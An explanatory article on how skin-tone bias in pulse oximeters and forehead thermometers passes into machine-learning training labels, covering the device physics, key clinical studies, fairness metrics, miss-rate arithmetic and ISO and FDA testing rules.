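# How Biased Measuring Instruments Corrupt Training Labels, and How Audits Can Find the Error

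## How a sensor reading becomes a training label

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples that already carry an answer, called a label. In medicine, the label is often a "yes" or "no" that depends on which side of a cut-off an instrument's measurement falls. Some instruments err more for one group of people than for another, and their errors pass into the labels. A well-studied case is the pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a fingertip to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. On average, it reads higher on darker skin. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference of 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points across five devices tested in English intensive care units. As a result, the oximeter misses more cases of hypoxemia, or low blood oxygen, in darker-skinned patients.

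KFF Health News' *FDA's Promised Guidance on Pulse Oximeters* describes one such patient, a Black man in his sixties with emphysema. His oximeter showed a saturation well above 88%, the level that signals urgent danger. His doctor, Noha Aboelata of a community clinic in Oakland, California, thought he was sicker than that and sent him for a laboratory test, which confirmed that he needed oxygen at home. If she had trusted the oximeter, his chart would have held only its reading. A researcher who later labeled every patient below 88% as hypoxemic would have labeled him "not hypoxemic", and nobody using the dataset would have had a reason to doubt it.

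Clinicians usually rely on the pulse oximeter. An arterial blood test is more accurate, but it requires a painful needle stick and measures oxygen only at the moment of the draw. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 study of emergency patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, the family of lung diseases that includes emphysema, in which only 1.1% of patients had an arterial blood test. For many patients, the oximeter's reading is the only oxygen measurement on record.

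### From light to a percentage

Hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has an oxygenated and a deoxygenated form. Arterial oxygen saturation is the oxygenated form's share of the two in arterial blood. It is called SaO2 when a laboratory machine measures it in a blood sample, and SpO2 when the oximeter estimates it through the skin.

The estimate rests on a difference in color. Deoxygenated hemoglobin absorbs more red light, and oxygenated hemoglobin absorbs more infrared. As Moon, Daino and colleagues (2026), in *Pulse Oximetry*, explain, the probe has one light-emitting diode (LED) at 660 nanometers, which is red, and another at 940 nanometers, which is infrared, with a detector that measures how much of each gets through. Skin, bone and venous blood absorb light as well, and far more of it than the arteries do. To isolate the arteries the device uses the heartbeat. Each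 beat pushes fresh arterial blood into the finger and dims the light slightly, so the signal has a small pulsing part (AC) on top of a large steady part (DC). The device divides one by the other for each color and then takes the ratio of the two results:

R = (AC₆₆₀ / DC₆₆₀) ÷ (AC₉₄₀ / DC₉₄₀)

When blood loses oxygen, the red pulse grows relative to the infrared one and R rises, so a high R means a low saturation.

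Optical theory alone cannot convert R into a percentage, because tissue scatters light and the length of its path is unknown. Manufacturers do the conversion by experiment. Healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen through a mask while technicians record R and draw arterial blood at the same moments. The manufacturer then fits a curve, such as SpO2 = a₀ + a₁R + a₂R² + …, to the paired measurements and builds it into the device. On a typical curve, R = 1 corresponds to about 85%. *Pulse oximeter bench tests under different simulated skin tones* notes that the curves differ between manufacturers, who keep them secret. An SpO2 value is therefore the output of a small statistical model trained on the volunteers' data.

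### Where melanin enters

In theory, skin color should not affect the calculation. Melanin, the pigment in the skin's outer layer, lets through a fraction k of the light at a given wavelength. It reduces the pulsing part (AC) and the steady part (DC) by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, since (k × AC) / (k × DC) = AC / DC.

That cancellation is exact only for light of a single wavelength, and an LED emits a band some 20 to 50 nanometers wide. Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in the band more strongly, so the light that gets through has a longer average wavelength. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) explain in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* that the two forms of hemoglobin differ less in how much light they absorb at those longer red wavelengths. R therefore comes out too small, and a smaller R gives a higher SpO2 reading. Suppose,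 for illustration, that the calibration curve were the straight line SpO2 = 110 − 25R. An R of 0.80 would give a reading of 90%. If pigment lowered R by a tenth, to 0.72, the reading would rise to 92% with no change in the blood.

Blaney and Fantini (2026), in *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement*, tested the idea in a physics simulation. The calibration curve shifted as melanin increased with LEDs, but not with ideal single-wavelength lasers. The simulated error grew with more pigment and with lower saturation, where an error does the most harm. A simulated slab of tissue is very different from a finger, but there is also evidence from animals. Putcha and colleagues used Hampshire pigs, which have patches of dark and pale skin, so they could compare both skin tones on the same animal with the same blood supply. The red-light signal changed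 less with oxygen under the dark patches.

Bandwidth may not be the whole explanation. In *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues (2023) point out that the standard conversion assumes the same relation between R and saturation in everyone, including the same ratio between the path lengths of the two colors. Pigment changes both absorption and scattering, so that assumption can fail even without a broad band of wavelengths. In *Analysis of the Effect of Skin Pigmentation and Oxygen Saturation*, Al-Halawani, Qassem and Kyriacou (2025) used a simulation and found that darker skin cut the signal by 3–4% at 660 nanometers and by less than 0.2% at 940. Blaney and Fantini think the mechanisms may add up. The distinction matters when designing an oximeter, since lasers would remove the bandwidth effect but might leave the others.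 It matters less when working with existing readings, because both accounts predict readings that are too high on darker skin.

The readings are too high on dark skin because the calibration curve is fitted mostly to light-skinned volunteers, who usually make up about 85% of the group according to Benner and colleagues. A curve fitted mostly to dark-skinned volunteers would instead give readings that are too low on light skin.

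### From a percentage to a label

The *true state* is what a label is meant to capture, such as whether the patient's arterial oxygen is low, and the *recorded label* is what the dataset contains. In the version where nobody ordered the test, the Oakland man's true state is "hypoxemic" and his recorded label is "not hypoxemic".

A recent model shows how the recorded label comes about in practice. Baek, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning*, wanted to warn anesthesiologists a minute before a child's oxygen fell. They cut the monitoring data from 800 operations at a hospital in Seoul into one-minute segments. A segment got the label "hypoxemia" if SpO2 dropped below 95% within the following minute, and every other segment got the label "non-hypoxemia". The researchers knew that oximeters produce false readings.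 They excluded events with a badly distorted waveform or with a pulse rate that disagreed with the heart monitor, and two anesthesiologists reviewed the labels. Those checks are good at catching a loose probe or a moving hand. A clean, steady signal that happens to read two points too high would pass all of them. (The study did not look at skin tone; its labeling rule is what matters here.)

The rule is normal for the field. Lee, In and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, reviewed eight AI studies of hypoxemia around surgery and found that all eight took their labels from SpO2, with cut-offs from below 90% to below 95%. They put all eight in the top tier for the quality of their outcome definitions because they considered SpO2 objective. It is objective in the sense that any two people who apply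 the same cut-off to a reading will record the same label, but the rating does not cover whether SpO2 is equally accurate for every patient.

SpO2 was also one of the inputs, or *features*, of Baek and colleagues' model. A biased feature is a milder problem than a biased label. Suppose an oximeter reads two points high in one group, and arterial blood samples supply the labels. A model can learn from those labels that a reading of 93% in this group really means 91%, provided that its inputs include skin tone or something that tracks it. If it doesn't learn this, comparing its predictions with the arterial results will reveal the errors. If the same oximeter supplies the labels instead, the true value of 91% appears nowhere in the data, so the data can't be used to learn the correction or test it. Often the oximeter supplies both the features and the labels. In *Anesthesiologist-level forecasting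 of hypoxemia with only SpO2 data using deep learning*, Erion, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained a model on oximeter data alone, and it forecast hypoxemia better than anesthesiologists who had the full operating-room record. This shows that the model can predict oximeter readings well, but how well it predicts blood oxygen depends on the oximeter's accuracy.

Two rates describe how an instrument's errors reach the labels. The *miss rate* is the share of truly positive cases that the instrument records as negative. The *false alarm rate* is the share of truly negative cases that it records as positive. Medical papers usually call them the false negative rate and the false positive rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients truly have low oxygen. If the oximeter records 80 of those 100 as low, its miss rate is 20%. If it also records 45 of the other 900 as low, its false alarm rate is 5%. False alarms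 can come from a weak or disturbed signal, which, according to Moon and colleagues, can push R toward 1 and make the display show about 85% whatever the true oxygen level.

The miss rate is easy to confuse with figures for hidden hypoxemia (a low SaO2 despite an acceptable SpO2), because papers divide by different totals. Martin and colleagues count only patients with an SaO2 below 88% and report the share whose SpO2 was above 92%. Benner and colleagues use nearly the same cut-offs but report overall risk as a share of all patients. Their figure is much smaller because most of those patients have plenty of oxygen.

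*Label bias* is error in the recorded labels that is systematically more frequent in one group, or that runs in a different direction there. Random error that affects everyone equally makes labels noisier but is not label bias. A difference in scatter between groups is enough to cause label bias, even if the average reading is the same. Imagine an oximeter with no average error in either of two groups, whose readings have a standard deviation of 3 points in one and 4 in the other. Among patients with a true saturation of 88%, a rule that labels readings below 92% as hypoxemic will miss about 9% of the first group and 16% of the second. This is a real concern with oximeters. Benner and colleagues report more scatter as well as a higher average on darker skin, and the finger models in *Quantitative evaluation of skin pigmentation effects on photoplethysmography* gave a weaker and noisier pulse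 signal as pigment increased.

### The fairness metrics, and which of them use labels

Researchers usually check whether a model treats groups alike by computing a fairness metric, which compares the model's behavior between groups. Three such metrics are common.

A model satisfies *equalized odds* if its true positive rate (the share of positive cases it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of negative cases it flags) are each the same in every group. *Calibration by group* applies to models that output a probability. Of the patients in each group to whom the model assigns a 20% risk, for example, about 20% should turn out to be positive. *Demographic parity* requires only that the model flag the same share of each group.

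Computing either of the first two requires knowing which cases are positive, which in practice means relying on the recorded labels. In *Fairness On The Ground*, an account of fairness work at Facebook, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) observe that both metrics treat measured labels as the truth. They add that papers often acknowledge that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias. They were writing about human reviewers, but the same problem arises with sensors. The man in Oakland has a negative recorded label, so the evaluation counts a false positive if a model correctly flags him as hypoxemic and a correct answer if it misses him. A model can therefore score well on either metric and still fail one group.

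Demographic parity is calculated from only the predictions and each patient's group, so wrong labels don't directly affect the calculation, though they may still have affected the model that made the predictions. A gap in flagging rates is also hard to interpret by itself, because one group may actually have low oxygen more often than another.

Baek and colleagues also tested their model on 134 operations from another Korean hospital, which was a fair test of whether it would work on new patients. But the labels there came from the same SpO2 rule, so the test could not show whether the rule was right. The same problem arises whenever one instrument labels both the training set and the test set.

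Michael Sjoding, a doctor in Ann Arbor, Michigan, recalls in ACP Hospitalist's *The problem with pulse ox* (2022) that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several colleagues had patients with normal pulse oximeter readings, but when someone "just by chance" drew arterial blood, the true saturation was lower. At first none of them could work out why. Sjoding's group then compared the two measurements in thousands of Black and White patients and published the result in December 2020. Charpignon, Carrel and colleagues (2023) advise in *Going beyond the means* that studies defining their outcomes by pulse oximetry may need a second way of measuring oxygen.

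## Measuring the oximeter's error across skin tones

Researchers measure an oximeter's error by taking a reading and an arterial blood sample at the same moment, then subtracting the sample's oxygen saturation (SaO2) from the oximeter's reading (SpO2). Readings vary, so a single pair isn't very useful. Researchers use thousands of pairs to calculate the average error, which medical device specialists call *bias*, and the spread around that average, which they call *precision*. Either can differ between groups of patients.

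As early as 2005, Bickler and colleagues found that some oximeters read too high in healthy volunteers with dark skin, as *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* recounts. They later found that the error was greatest when SaO2 was below 80%. Until 2020, nobody knew how much the error mattered for hospital patients.

### The 2020 study and its weak points

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, a letter by Sjoding's group to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, used pairs that hospitals had already recorded. They came from adults on supplemental oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital in early 2020 and from intensive care patients at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The Michigan set had 10,789 pairs from 1,333 White and 276 Black patients, and the 178-hospital set had 37,308 pairs from 7,342 White and 1,050 Black patients (Physician's Weekly, 2021).

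The study defined hidden hypoxemia as an SaO2 below 88% while the oximeter showed 92% to 96%. In Michigan, 12% of the readings in that range from Black patients came with hidden hypoxemia, compared with 4% of those from White patients. In the larger set, the figures were 17% and 6%, according to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020), a group at the University of Washington.

The percentages from Sjoding's group are the share of acceptable readings that were wrong, not miss rates. A doctor at the bedside wants to know this share, but it depends on how common low oxygen is in each patient group as well as on the instrument.

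In two groups of 1,000 patients, a hypothetical oximeter shows 92% to 96% for one in ten patients whose SaO2 is below 88%, and for half of everyone else. If 50 patients in the first group are below 88%, then 5 of the 480 readings in the 92% to 96% range are wrong, or 1%. If 150 patients in the second group are below 88%, then 15 of 440 are wrong, or 3.4%. The second rate is more than three times the first only because more patients in that group have an SaO2 below 88%.

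The hospitals sampled blood only from patients whose doctors ordered the test, and a doctor is more likely to order a painful test for a patient who looks sicker than the oximeter reading suggests. The 12% and 4% figures therefore probably overstate how often patients at large have low oxygen despite an acceptable reading. The comparison between the groups would also be skewed if doctors waited until Black patients were sicker before testing them, but we can't tell from the records whether they did.

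The two measurements in a pair could also be up to 10 minutes apart, as REBEL EM's *Racial Bias with Pulse Oximetry?* points out. A patient's saturation can fall several points in that time, so the measurements can differ even if the oximeter was accurate. This adds to the errors of both groups, but it creates a gap between them only if the delays were longer, or the oxygen levels less steady, in one group. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* offers a partial check. The median delay was 4 minutes for both Black and White children, and the average error was still larger in Black children, at 4.3 points against 3.5.

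*Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry* (Gudelunas, Lipnick and colleagues, 2023) raises a less obvious problem, which is that laboratories report saturation in two ways. *Functional* saturation, which an oximeter estimates, is the oxygenated share of the hemoglobin that can carry oxygen. *Fractional* saturation is the oxygenated share of all hemoglobin, including the part that carbon monoxide or a chemical change has left unable to carry oxygen. In the patients whom Martin and colleagues studied, those two unusable forms had median shares of 1.2% and 0.7%. At those levels, a functional saturation of 90% corresponds to a fractional one of about 88%, so a researcher who mixes the two will find a "bias" of nearly two points that comes from how the laboratory calculates saturation.

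Race is a poor substitute for skin tone. Patients recorded as Black have a wide range of skin tones, as do patients recorded as Asian. Putting lighter and darker skin into one category usually dilutes an effect of pigment, so a comparison by race may understate it. But race is also correlated with which hospital a patient goes to, and so which oximeter the staff use, and with how ill the patient is on arrival. Those differences could widen or narrow the measured gap. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* cites a study of Covid-19 patients by Crooks and colleagues in which, at an SaO2 of 85% to 89%, oximeters read too high by an average of 5.8 points in Asian patients, 3.9 in Black patients and 2.4 in White patients. Pigment alone is unlikely to produce that order. Auditors who work from hospital records often have no better measure than race, as in BOLD, a public dataset of paired readings.

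The same laboratory paper objects that Sjoding's group, like most later researchers, pooled oximeters from several manufacturers and drew conclusions about oximeters in general. The objection is fair, and later device comparisons have confirmed it.

These weaknesses don't make the 2020 result wrong, and other hospital studies have found the same pattern in other settings. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* covers general wards in the US Veterans Health Administration, where Black patients had more hidden hypoxemia, a larger average error and more scatter. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concludes that hidden hypoxemia is likely more common in Black than in White patients, with Asian, Latinx and Indigenous patients probably in between. But these studies share many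 of the same weaknesses, so adding more of them is of limited help. Answering the question required paired readings taken at the same moment, on known devices, from people whose skin tone had been measured.

### Skin tone measured with an instrument

Martin and colleagues collected such pairs in a study called EXAKT. They recruited 903 adults on ventilators in 24 English intensive care units between June 2022 and August 2024, and deliberately included more people with darker skin than a random sample would. The design addressed nearly all the weak points of the hospital records. The patients already had a catheter in an artery, from which staff drew blood routinely, so sampling did not depend on someone doubting the oximeter. Just before a routine draw, staff put two study oximeters on fingers of the same hand, waited for the readings to settle, wrote them down and took the blood immediately.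 The laboratory value was always functional saturation. Staff based treatment on a separate oximeter, so the study readings could not influence anyone's care.

The five devices were inexpensive fingertip models that England's National Health Service (NHS) had supplied to Covid patients at home. Each patient tried up to two of them, which gave 11,018 pairs from 5,656 blood samples.

For skin tone, the researchers used a spectrophotometer, a handheld instrument that measures the light the skin reflects. They took four readings on the back of the hand and converted them into the *individual typology angle* (ITA). The formula, which *Agreement of consumer wearable pulse oximeters across activity conditions and skin pigmentation* sets out, uses two numbers from a standard system for describing color:

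ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* is how yellow the color is. Skin with an L* of 65 and a b* of 15 has an ITA of 45°, which counts as light. If L* is 35 instead, the ITA is −45°, which counts as dark. Because ITA is continuous, a researcher can measure how the error changes with each degree, and no one has to sort people into categories by eye. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* (Leeb, Auchus and colleagues, 2024) compared ITA with a common color scale read by eye in 34 volunteers, and found that people using the scale often classed volunteers as darkly pigmented when their measured ITA was not in that range.

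All five NHS devices read higher on darker skin. At the same SaO2, they read on average 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for a patient with an ITA of −44° (the median in the dark group) than for one with an ITA of 46° (the median in the light group). A clinician might well dismiss a difference of 1.5 points.

The miss rates are harder to dismiss. Martin and colleagues counted a patient as hypoxemic if SaO2 was 92% or lower, and looked at how often the oximeter still showed more than 94%. Depending on the device, this happened 7.6% to 62.2% of the time for patients with dark skin and 1.2% to 26.9% of the time for patients with light skin. The same device had the highest miss rate in both groups. Across the five devices, the miss rate on dark skin was 2.3 to 7.1 times the rate on light skin.

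The 94% cut-off came from guidance in which the NHS told Covid patients at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or below and to go to an emergency department if it was 92% or below. A patient with a true saturation of 91% but a reading of 95% would have had no instruction to seek help.

False alarms, in which an oximeter showed low oxygen in a patient who had enough, instead became less common as skin tone darkened. Martin and colleagues therefore argue against saying simply that oximeters work worse on dark skin. All five devices read too high when saturation was low and too low when it was high. If skin pigment pushes a reading upward, the error grows in a patient at 88% but can shrink in a patient at 98%. Most patients in the study were well oxygenated (only 16% of blood samples had an SaO2 of 92% or less), so an auditor who averaged the error over everyone could conclude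 that a device was more accurate on dark skin. The auditor needs to average the error over readings near the cut-off that decides the label.

Darker skin may do more than shift the oximeter's readings by a fixed amount. Martin and colleagues also calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a patient with hypoxemia gets a lower reading than a patient without it. If pigment only added the same number of points to every reading in a group, the order of those readings would not change, and neither would the group's AUC. But the AUC tended to fall with darker skin, which suggests that the readings lost some information about oxygen that changing the cut-off cannot recover.

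Critically ill people often have poor blood flow to the fingers, so the errors in this study may be larger than they would be at home, where people use these devices. The study also had too few patients below 88% to estimate the rate of hidden hypoxemia precisely, although that rate too tended to rise with darker skin. It tested five cheap fingertip models and did not assess the oximeters attached to the hospital monitors, whose readings fill most hospital datasets. Martin and colleagues cite a pilot study in which a critical care oximeter approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave readings that were considerably too high in patients with darker skin, but that study had only 12 patients.

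### How a small shift becomes a large miss rate

Even a shift of 1.5 points can more than double a miss rate, because many patients are close to the cut-off.

Suppose a patient's true saturation is 90%, and a rule labels readings of 92% or lower as hypoxemic. If the oximeter's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, the rule misses this patient when the reading is more than 2 points too high. That is one standard deviation, and it happens 16% of the time. If every reading is shifted up by 1.5 points, the readings center on 91.5%, and the rule misses the patient when the remaining error is more than half a point. That is a quarter of a standard deviation, and it happens 40% of the time.

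For a patient whose true saturation is 94%, the same shift reduces the chance of a false alarm, meaning a reading of 92% or lower, from 16% to 4%. The table also includes a shift of 0.6 points, the smallest that Martin and colleagues found.

| Shift in the reading | True value 90%: chance of a miss | True value 94%: chance of a false alarm | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 0.6 points | 24% | 10% | 2.1 |
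| 1.5 points | 40% | 4% | 2.5 |

The effect is strongest near the cut-off. For a patient at 85%, the same 1.5-point shift raises the chance of a miss from about 0.02% to 0.3%, which is a large relative increase but affects very few patients. A given shift therefore does more damage to the labels in a dataset with many patients within a few points of the cut-off than in one where most people are either healthy or very ill. The damage also depends on the device's overall error. Martin and colleagues found that oximeters that tended to read high for everyone had high miss rates in every group, while those that tended to read low had more false alarms instead.

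The last column of the table shows accuracy root mean square, or ARMS, the figure by which regulators and manufacturers usually judge an oximeter. To compute it, they square the error of each pair, average the squares and take the square root. Squaring removes the sign, so a reading two points too high counts the same as one two points too low. For a group with a steady average error, the result combines that error with the scatter:

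ARMS² = (average error)² + (standard deviation)²

With a scatter of 2 points, a shift of 1.5 points raises ARMS from 2.0 to 2.5. Both values are under the limit of 3 that the FDA has used since 2013, even though the chance of a miss is 16% for the patient in the example without the shift and 40% for the patient with it.

ARMS can be the same in two groups even when the device misses far more often in one of them. Suppose an oximeter reads 0.75 points low on light skin and 0.75 points high on dark skin, with an ARMS of 2.1 in both groups. For a true value of 90%, the chance of a miss is 8% on light skin and 27% on dark skin. Something similar happened in EXAKT, where the devices read low at some saturations and high at others. Martin and colleagues found no consistent pattern in ARMS across skin tones, because most of the ARMS came from scatter and the shifts partly canceled.

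A manufacturer's ARMS figure is of little help in auditing labels, because an auditor can't convert it into a miss rate without knowing how much of it is average error, in which direction, and for which patients.

### Why studies disagree

Only some oximeters read high on dark skin. Hughes, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*, tested 34 models on healthy adults in a laboratory, lowering their SaO2 in steps from 100% to 70%. They measured skin tone on the back of the finger with a spectrophotometer. Eleven of the 34 models had a more positive average error in participants with dark skin than in those with light skin. Leeb and colleagues found worse performance in the darkest category in nine of the 11 fingertip models they tested, so the share evidently depends much on which models a laboratory tests and how it defines worse performance.

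Two reports, each on a single product, found almost no difference between skin tones. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* combines nine studies of one device, with more than 10,000 pairs. The only significant difference in average error between dark and light skin was 0.28 points, at saturations of 70% to 80%. Medical Economics (2025) reports a study of Masimo's SET technology in 50 hospital patients, the first of a planned 502, with an ARMS of 1.47 and no meaningful difference by skin tone. Fifty patients are too few to rule out a modest gap, especially if few of them had low oxygen. Still, a well-made device may have very little error related to skin tone, which is another reason to identify the device that produced a set of readings before assuming anything about them.

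An oximeter's error depends on the patient as well as the device. Gudelunas and colleagues tested two oximeters widely used in hospitals, one from Nellcor and one from Masimo, on 146 healthy volunteers and collected 9,763 pairs. They also recorded the *perfusion index*, which is the pulsing part of the infrared signal as a percentage of the steady part (AC divided by DC in the oximeter's calculation). A low index, which they defined as under 1%, means that little blood is reaching the finger.

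In volunteers with light skin, overly high readings were associated with a low perfusion index but not with low oxygen. In those with medium or dark skin, the error grew as either perfusion or oxygen fell. When perfusion was low, the oximeters showed 92% to 96% despite an SaO2 below 88% in 1.1% of cases for light skin, 8.2% for medium skin and 21.1% for dark skin. Sjoding's group used the same cut-offs and found a smaller gap. Mistiming and doctors' choices cannot explain the gap here, because the pairs came from volunteers whose oxygen the researchers held steady. Gudelunas and colleagues think the combination of dark skin and low perfusion is the likely cause of the racial differences in hospital records. A weakness of their study is that they classified skin tone by eye on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to describe how skin responds to the sun.

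This partly explains why a device can be accurate on volunteers but inaccurate on hospital patients. Warm, healthy people have a strong pulse in the finger, but patients in shock or on drugs that narrow the blood vessels often do not. In *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit*, two of three oximeters tested on 100 patients had ARMS values of 3.36% and 3.61%, above the FDA's limit of 3%.

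EquiOx, a study of 631 intensive care patients at a public hospital in San Francisco, also found more uncertainty in readings from patients with dark skin. Carolyn Hendrickson, its first author, presented the results at a cardiology meeting in 2025. According to the American College of Cardiology's *EquiOx*, the oximeters read too low on average in every group, but less so in patients with dark skin. The average alone therefore makes the devices look most accurate in that group, even though about a fifth of all readings were too high and such readings were more common on dark skin. EXAKT found the same pattern in a different country. Only 14% of the EquiOx patients had dark skin as measured by the spectrophotometer, and Hendrickson called for larger studies with more of these patients and more readings at low saturations.

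Earlier prospective studies, in which researchers collected new pairs of readings rather than searching old records, had disagreed. Martin and colleagues describe two of the largest. One, with 394 intensive care patients, found a larger average error on darker skin. The other, with 400 hospital inpatients and outpatients, found no effect of skin tone. In both, researchers judged skin tone by eye, which would make any effect harder to detect. The second also included outpatients, who are less likely to have low oxygen or poor circulation, the conditions in which Gudelunas and colleagues saw the effect grow. Differences between the devices could account for the rest of the disagreement, so both results can be right for the patients and oximeters studied.

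Despite all the objections, it is still true that many oximeter models read high on dark skin. The error is small on average and worst in patients with low oxygen and weak circulation. This detail is useful to an auditor because those patients supply most of the positive labels, even though they are a small part of most datasets.

### What regulators require a manufacturer to test

Manufacturers usually demonstrate accuracy under a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The 2017 version requires only ten participants and an ARMS of 4% or less. Martin and colleagues find that it has no skin-tone requirement, while *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* reports a minimum of two "darkly pigmented" people. Even two people would be too few to reveal a shift of about one point.

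ISO was still revising the standard when Martin and colleagues published in January 2026. The 2025 draft raises the minimum to 24 participants. At least six must come from the three darkest categories of the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone scale, and at least six from the lightest categories.

The FDA proposed a much larger test in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). The draft recommends 150 or more healthy volunteers and at least 3,000 pairs, with SaO2 ranging from 70% to 100%. At least a quarter of the volunteers should come from each of three bands of the Monk scale, and at least half of those in the darkest band should have an ITA of −50° or lower on the forehead. None of the volunteers should have taken part in the study that produced the device's calibration curve, just as a machine learning model should be tested on people it was not fitted to.

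The overall ARMS must be under 3%. The difference in average error between any two bands of skin tone must be under 1.5 points when SaO2 is above 85%, and under 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%. The same limits apply to the difference in average error across a 100° change in ITA at the finger. The manufacturer must show 95% confidence for each criterion that the device meets it.

Hughes and colleagues tried out the old and new rules on their 34 oximeters, using groups of 24 participants:

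| Rule | Oximeters that passed, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| ISO, 2017 | 28 |
| FDA, 2013 | 22 |
| ISO, expected revision | 21 |
| FDA, expected revision | 1 |

They also simulated what the results would have been if the laboratory had recruited different people. Eighteen of the oximeters could pass or fail depending on who was in the group.

One person's readings tend to share the same error, so twenty pairs of readings from one volunteer give a good estimate of the device's error on that volunteer's finger but are little help in estimating its error on anyone else's. If the average error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap between six people with dark skin and six with light skin has a standard error of about 0.9 points. An oximeter with no true gap would then show a gap larger than 0.9 points, in either direction, in about a third of tests. With 38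 people in each group, roughly the FDA's minimum, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points.

Small group sizes may also explain many of the 33 failures under the FDA's rule, which only one oximeter passed. With a standard error of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.7 points either side of the measured gap, so even a measured gap of zero would not show that an oximeter's true gap is under 1.5 points. Hughes and colleagues found that more devices passed when the groups were larger.

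An oximeter could just meet the FDA's limit of 1.5 points and still produce labels with very different miss rates across skin tones. Martin and colleagues point out that 1.5 points is at the upper end of what they measured in their five devices, some of which missed far more hypoxemia on dark skin. In the last row of the earlier table, a shift of 1.5 points raises the chance of a miss from 16% to 40%.

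The volunteers are also healthy, so the main test would largely avoid the combination of dark skin and weak circulation that Gudelunas and colleagues found troublesome. If a manufacturer labels a device for use at low perfusion, the FDA suggests checking it with a bench simulator. In the same draft, the agency warns that these simulators may not represent every physiological and optical factor and are unsuitable for evaluating SpO2 accuracy.

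The FDA had not finalized the guidance by October 2026. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had listed a pulse oximeter document among its plans, under a changed title. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalizing the pulse oximeter guidance is in the second tier of the agency's priorities for the next fiscal year, which it published at the start of October. Until then, the 2013 guidance stands, with its single limit on ARMS. Even the final version would be a recommendation without legal force, and its test for differences between skin tones is meant for new oximeters, while the readings hospitals have already stored came from old ones.

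## Other devices, and how to tell device error from a real difference between groups

Hospital datasets also take labels from thermometers, jaundice meters, brain sensors and breathing tests. Several of these err more for one group than another, but the oximeter's error does not reliably predict theirs. *Skin Tone in Biophotonics* (Ramella-Roman, Toussaint and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of studies of optical devices and concludes that the size and nature of the skin-tone effect vary with the type of device, its geometry and the measuring conditions. An auditor therefore has to establish the direction and cause of the error for each device separately. For some devices, the auditor also has to ask whether the groups really differ in the quantity being measured, a question that arterial blood measurements largely settle for the oximeter.

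### Forehead thermometers and missed fevers

A temporal artery thermometer is an infrared sensor that a nurse sweeps across the forehead. It estimates body temperature from the heat the skin radiates. An oral thermometer measures temperature by contact under the tongue.

Sivasubramanium Bhavani of Emory University and colleagues compared oral and forehead thermometers using the records of four hospitals from 2014 to 2021. ACP Hospitalist's *Forehead thermometers may be less accurate than oral thermometers in Black patients* (2022) describes the design. The patients were adults with a suspected infection, meaning that doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics within 24 hours of arrival. For each patient, the researchers used the first oral and forehead readings taken within an hour of each other on the first day. They excluded readings taken after a dose of acetaminophen, which lowers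 fever. They defined fever as a temperature of 38 °C or higher.

| | Black patients (2,031) | White patients (2,344) |
|---|---|---|
| Average oral temperature | 37.05 °C | 36.95 °C |
| Average forehead temperature | 36.98 °C | 36.97 °C |
| Fever by oral thermometer | 13.2% | 10.2% |
| Fever by forehead thermometer | 10.1% | 10.8% |

The odds of finding a fever were 26% lower with the forehead thermometer than with the oral one in Black patients, but did not differ significantly in White patients. The difference in Black patients also held at fever cut-offs of 38.3 °C and 38.5 °C, and it was stronger in those who had both readings within an hour of arrival. Among these 265 Black patients, the oral thermometer found fever in 35.8% and the forehead thermometer in 23.4%.

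As with the oximeter, an average over all patients probably understates the error near the cut-off. In Black patients, forehead readings were on average 0.07 °C lower than oral ones. If every forehead reading were lower by exactly that amount, the only missed fevers would be those with an oral temperature between 38.00 °C and 38.07 °C, and 3% of all patients are unlikely to fall in so narrow a band. The forehead readings were probably too low by a larger amount in feverish patients than in the rest.

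The table's percentages do not give a miss rate, because some patients show a fever only on the oral thermometer and others only on the forehead thermometer, and these disagreements partly cancel in the totals.

Bhavani's group could not tell whether the fault lay in the device or in how staff used it, for instance by not scanning enough of the forehead. According to Emory University (2022), the group also suggested skin emissivity as a possible cause. Emissivity is how efficiently a surface radiates heat, with a perfect radiator at 1. An infrared device has to assume a value, usually 0.98 for skin. If dark skin had a lower emissivity, the device would read it as cooler than it is.

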